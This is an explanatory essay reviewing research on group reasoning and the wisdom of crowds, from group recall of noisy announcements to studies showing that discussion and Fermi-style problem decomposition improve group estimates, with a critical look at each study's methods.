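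Pooling works better when people try to reconstruct something they heard. In *Collective Cognition in Humans*, Clément, Krause and colleagues (2013) played two noisy announcements to 167 students in Bielefeld, in 21 groups of seven or eight. One announcement asked passengers on flight LG 327 to Stettin to go to gate C 31 immediately. The students had a minute to write down what they had heard, then another four minutes either to improve their own version or to agree on a joint one. Each group worked individually on one announcement and jointly on the other.

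The researchers counted how many words would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn the correct announcement into the students' version, and divided this by its length. The German announcements had about 19 words, so the average scores correspond to roughly these numbers of errors:

| Version of the announcement | Error rate | Errors in 19 words |
|---|---|---|
| Best member's, before discussion | 0.37 | 7 |
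| Group's, after discussion | 0.29 | 5 to 6 |
| Best combination of the members' words | 0.16 | 3 |

Groups therefore beat their best member, a demanding benchmark when there are eight people to choose from. Extra time alone does not seem to explain this result. When students kept working by themselves, the best member's error rate fell from 0.41 to 0.37, which was not statistically significant. But the researchers could not compare the two conditions directly, because scores also depended on the announcement and the order of the tasks.

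Hardly any of the improvement came from words that nobody had written down. Only six of the 375 words the researchers classified (under 2%) were new. For 307 (82%), the group used the word given by all or most of the members who had written something. Clément and colleagues use the term "assembly bonus" only when a group beats every possible combination of its members' answers, and they found no sign of that.

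Several differences between the two kinds of task could explain why groups handle announcements better. A person who heard "Stettin" can say so, and the others may recognise it or see that it fits where a destination should go. Nobody has to give up a preferred candidate to accept the word, and it fills a gap for many members, since on average 42% had left any given word blank.

When members hear a noisy announcement, the most popular answer is more likely to be right, because noise makes them mishear different words but they often agree on a word that several of them heard clearly. Following the majority therefore helps in that task, but it does harm in a hidden profile, where the experimenter has arranged the facts so that members agree on the wrong option.

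The psychologist Stefan Herzog, who was not involved in the study, told Science News that the findings suggest groups are especially good at problems with concrete solutions, but that it is still unclear why they succeed (*Groups recall travel details better than loners*). Ralf Kurvers, one of the researchers, thinks members may have used each other's confidence to decide which words to trust, but Herzog cautioned that some people are confident when they are wrong.

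The contrast between the tasks also depends partly on the benchmark. Researchers usually compare hidden-profile groups with groups whose members each have all the facts, but they compared the announcement groups with their best members. A group that solves a hidden profile when no member favored the right answer at first has also beaten its best member. The announcement groups also failed to use much of what they knew, making nearly twice as many errors as they would have by choosing the best words from their own notes.

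## What does discussion add when the answer is a number?

When the answer is a number, a group can easily reach one that no member had. If two people guess 200 and 300 and settle on 250, their answer is new, but neither needed a new idea to reach it. Exactly correct answers are also rare, so counting new ones is not very informative. Researchers instead measure how far each estimate is from the truth, and they compare the group's estimate with the average of the members' initial answers.

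Averaging works well when estimates are independent and lie evenly on both sides of the truth, as *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains. It fails when most people err in the same direction. Suppose two groups guess how many steps there are inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires, which has 206:

| Members' guesses | Average error of the members | Average guess | Error of the average guess |
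|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 150, 250, 340 | 85 | 210 | 4 |
| 40, 70, 100, 150 | 116 | 90 | 116 |

Averaging removes nearly all of the first group's error and none of the second's. Adding more people who also guess too low would not help.

The two parts of the error can be separated exactly. If *T* is the true number, *x* is a member's guess and *m* is the average guess, then:

average of (*x* − *T*)² = (*m* − *T*)² + average of (*x* − *m*)²

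The left side is the members' average squared error. The right side is the squared error of the average guess plus the spread of the guesses around it. A discussion that only brings the guesses closer together reduces the spread, so the members' average error falls, but the average guess is no better. To beat the benchmark, the group's answer has to be closer to the truth than *m*. The group can do this by finding a better way to work out the answer, but also by giving more weight to the members who know most.

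### When people see only each other's numbers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) makes the best-known case against social influence. Its 144 participants answered factual questions and could revise their answers after seeing either the average or all of the other answers. They did not see the reasoning behind those answers.

Lorenz and colleagues describe three harmful effects, which a small example can illustrate. Four people guess that the Obelisk has 60, 90, 110 and 220 steps, an average of 120. Each then moves halfway towards that average, so the guesses become 90, 105, 115 and 170.

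- The guesses are less varied, but their average is still 120.
- The true number, 206, used to lie between the lowest and highest guesses and is now above all of them, so the range would mislead an outsider.
- People may feel more confident because they agree more, although their average is no more accurate.

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) also warn in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* that when a crowd is biased, seeing other people's estimates concentrates its answers around the wrong value. Koriat similarly found that discussion can strengthen an error most people share.

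But the individuals in the example did improve, from an average error of 93 to 86. Farrell (2011) emphasised this benefit in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, a reply to the original paper. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) responded by warning of "collective tunnel vision". The two sides were partly measuring different things, since individuals can become more accurate while the crowd's average does not.

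In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that whether the average improves also depends on how the initial estimates are distributed and how far a few people dominate the network. If those few happen to be accurate, their influence can help.

### Four groups against 1,400 people

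In a discussion, people can give reasons as well as numbers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tested the effect of this on an audience of 5,180 at a public event in Buenos Aires:

1. People answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each.
2. They formed groups of five, which had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions.
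3. They answered all eight questions alone again.

The main results come from the 280 groups with complete answer sheets. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' initial answers. Individuals' errors fell by 31%. But a single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' initial guesses.

These results are compatible because group answers were less biased but varied a lot. Navajas and colleagues found that discussion reduced differences within groups and increased differences between them. The following invented figures show how this could produce the pattern, assuming that random errors are independent from group to group:

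| Estimate from each group | Shared bias | Random error | Typical error, one group | Typical error, average of four groups | Typical error, average of very many groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of initial guesses | 10 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer agreed in discussion | 4 | 13.6 | 14 | 8 | 4 |

A single group's answer has less bias but more random error than the average of a large crowd of individuals, and these differences offset each other. Averaging several groups reduces the random error but not the bias. The average of four groups can therefore be more accurate than the average of an enormous crowd, which still contains the bias that most people share.

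Groups could have become less biased without working out the answers afresh, by ignoring extreme guesses or following the person who seemed to know most. To check, Navajas and colleagues calculated what the groups would have answered under seven simple rules, including taking the median, weighting guesses by confidence and adopting the most confident person's guess. The real groups did better than all seven when the researchers averaged many of their answers.

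This makes it unlikely that all the groups used any one of these rules, but a group could change its method from question to question. It could also use information that the initial confidence ratings didn't capture. For example, someone who mentions having climbed the Eiffel Tower might deserve more weight than someone who is simply confident.

In a second experiment, 100 students in groups of five rated how they had reached their decisions on a scale from 0 to 10. The mean rating was 7.7 for sharing arguments and reasoning together, about 6 for following people who sounded confident, and about 4 for averaging their estimates. These ratings suggest that groups did more than average their estimates, but people may not accurately remember how they settled on a number after talking for a minute, and reasoning together probably sounds like the most respectable option.

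When people answered the questions their groups had not discussed a second time, the error of the crowd's average fell by less than 3%, so answering twice was not enough to produce the gain. But people also had an extra minute to think about the questions they discussed, so this comparison only partly answers the objection that the gain came from a second attempt.

### Discussion in a crowded room

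In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) tested whether discussion helps even when it can spread through an entire crowd. At science fairs in 11 French towns, 1,958 people worked in 33 groups averaging about 59, with one problem per group. People wrote down answers in silence for five minutes, then talked to their neighbours for ten minutes while still recording an answer every minute.

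Two of the problems asked for estimates:

| Question | True answer | Average individual error before discussion | Average individual error afterwards | Groups whose average answer improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts in the Empire State Building | 73 | 55 | 48 | 6 of 6 |
| Goals in the 2010 World Cup | 145 | 96 | 52 | 2 of 4 |

The World Cup discussions almost halved people's errors but did not reliably improve the average answer. They mainly brought extreme answers closer to the rest, which helps individuals more than the crowd. The discussions about lifts helped individuals less but were more useful for the crowd. Nearly everyone had guessed too low, and discussion raised their guesses, reducing an error that averaging could not remove. After discussion, the typical person was still wrong by about two-thirds of the true number.

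Mercier and Claidière conclude that the loss of variety did not harm the crowd's average on these problems. This only partly answers Lorenz's warning, because the evidence comes from ten groups and two estimation questions. The experiments also differed in that Lorenz's participants saw each other's estimates but could not ask about the reasoning behind them, as people in a discussion can.

Discussion helped far more when people could prove the number. In the same experiment, the share of correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem rose from 41% to 91%. On the lifts question, a person who knows that the building has 102 floors can explain why 10 lifts seems too few, but the number of floors doesn't prove that there are 73 lifts.

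People also moved much further towards the true answers than towards their group's initial average, which Mercier and Claidière attribute to arguments. But a few people who remembered the right number, or something close to it, could have had the same effect. Without recordings of the conversations, nobody can tell how often groups reasoned their way to a better estimate rather than adopting one that a member already had.

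### Combining guesses or splitting up the question

A team at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, including some of the researchers from the audience experiment, did record the conversations. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a group can agree on an estimate. It can combine its members' initial guesses, or it can split the question into easier parts, estimate each part and calculate a new answer. The second method is called Fermi estimation.

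One of the questions was how many episodes there are of the television series *Friends*. A group could reason that ten seasons of about 24 episodes makes 240, which is close to the true number, 236. The group could reach 240 even if every member had initially guessed below 150, whereas any average of those guesses would be below 150.

In the first of three studies, 500 people answered eight questions alone, discussed four of them in online groups of four, and then answered all eight again. They had up to five minutes to discuss each question. The researchers measured errors relative to how much people's answers to each question typically varied. On this scale, the average of a group's initial guesses had an error of 1.18, compared with 0.72 for the answer the group agreed on. A single group's answer was therefore more accurate than the average of its members' guesses, which had not happened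 in the audience experiment. The longer discussions may have helped, but the groups were also smaller and typed instead of talking.

Ten trained raters then read the chats and scored each from 0 to 10 on how much the group had combined its guesses and how much it had used Fermi estimation. Groups that scored high on one usually scored low on the other (correlation of −0.92).

The researchers print two chats about the Obelisk to illustrate the difference. In one, the members compared guesses ranging from 75 to 400 and settled on 250. In the other, they assumed the Obelisk was about 70 metres tall, like a 20-floor building. One member suggested ten steps per floor, or 200 in total. Another thought 15 was more realistic, which would make 300. Someone thought that was too many, and this group also settled on 250.

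The methods aren't always easy to tell apart, however. A member of the first group also compared the Obelisk to a 20-storey building, and the second group ended with what looks like a compromise between 200 and 300. Its first calculation, 200, was also the best, only six steps off.

Across all the chats, groups that used more Fermi estimation made smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), so these ratings account for about 4% of the variation in error. Groups that relied more on combining guesses made slightly larger errors (0.16). Before discussion, members' guesses were about equally accurate in chats dominated by one method and chats dominated by the other. Longer chats were not significantly more accurate, so the extra time Fermi estimation takes probably doesn't explain the result.

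It is less clear that splitting up the question made groups more accurate. Another set of raters scored how far groups had exchanged reasons of any kind. Their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the Fermi scores and predicted accuracy about as well. Groups that split up a question may also have included people who knew more about the subject, even if their first guesses were no better.

### Telling groups which method to use

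The second study tested cause and effect by randomly assigning 60 groups of four to one of two instructions. Half watched a short video with instructions to divide the question into smaller estimation problems, and the rest watched one with instructions to share and combine their initial estimates. Raters who did not know which video a group had seen confirmed that the instructions had changed how groups worked.

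Groups told to use Fermi estimation made smaller errors than the other groups, with a standardised difference (Cohen's *d*) of 0.26. If errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer from a Fermi group would be more accurate than one from the other groups about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the instruction made no difference. On average, Fermi groups' answers also beat 73% of their members' initial estimates (about 2.9 members out of four), compared with 63% (about 2.5) in the other groups. Fermi groups therefore often still fell short of their best member.

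The evidence for this effect is not strong. The reported probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 0.04, and Stafford points out in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* that 30 groups per condition are too few for a well-powered study. The test also appears to have counted each group's answers to different questions as separate observations, since a difference of 0.26 would be far from significant with only 60 observations. Answers from the same group are likely to be related, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than reported.

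The study also had no groups that were free to discuss the questions as they liked. The same difference could have arisen because Fermi estimation improved on ordinary discussion, or because the instruction to combine guesses made discussion worse by discouraging people from giving reasons.

Still, the study is better evidence of new reasoning than the earlier comparisons with averages. Both sets of groups had initial guesses to combine and the same amount of time to talk. If discussion helped only by selecting or weighting those guesses, telling groups to set them aside should not have made their answers more accurate.

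### Does the method need a group?

One person can also split a question into parts. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) studied Fermi-style strategies for people who make several estimates alone and combine them (*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*). If the method works as well without a partner, the gain in the second study would come from the method, not the exchange between members.

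Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested this in their third study by teaching Fermi estimation to 160 people. Half worked in groups of four, and the other half worked alone, typing their reasoning into a chat window that nobody else used. Everyone then gave a final answer individually.

| Condition | Improvement on questions worked on in the middle stage | Improvement on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
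| In a group | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Alone | 0.28 | 0.06 |

(The figures are standardised differences between people's initial and final errors.)

People who worked alone improved, but much less than those who worked in groups. They had time to think and a method to use, whereas the earlier experiments provided neither for the questions that nobody discussed. More time with the question is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage of discussion.

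The researchers suggest that group members correct each other's assumptions. Phrases such as "too much", "too little" and "better" were more common in groups, and people who had written or read more of them tended to make smaller errors afterwards. This fits the explanation, but people working alone have less reason to write such phrases even if they reconsider their assumptions. A correction can also make an estimate worse, as it did in the chat about the Obelisk, where the group moved from 200 to 250.

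The comparison also leaves out the most important benchmark for estimates, the average of the individual answers. A group member can benefit from four people's calculations instead of one. Suppose four people use Fermi estimation alone and conclude that the Obelisk has 150, 190, 250 and 310 steps. Their average error is 55. If they then met and only averaged their results, without correcting any assumptions, they would all leave with an answer of 225 and an error of 19.

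A fair test would compare each group's answer with the average of four estimates from people who had used the method alone. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues write that averaging the solo estimates gave poorer results than group discussion, a claim Stafford repeats, but the tests they report compare the errors of individuals. The analysis also seems to treat members of the same group as independent, although they had usually just agreed on an answer. The data are public, so other researchers could make the missing comparison without a new experiment.

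Even if groups passed that test, the new answer might not come from members reasoning together. One person could work out the whole calculation during the chat and persuade the others to accept it. Or one member might remember that *Friends* ran for ten seasons and another that a season had about 24 episodes. The answer of 240 would be new to both, but each would have already known one of the numbers behind it. Researchers could estimate how often each happened by tracing in the chat records who proposed each part of a calculation and who changed it.
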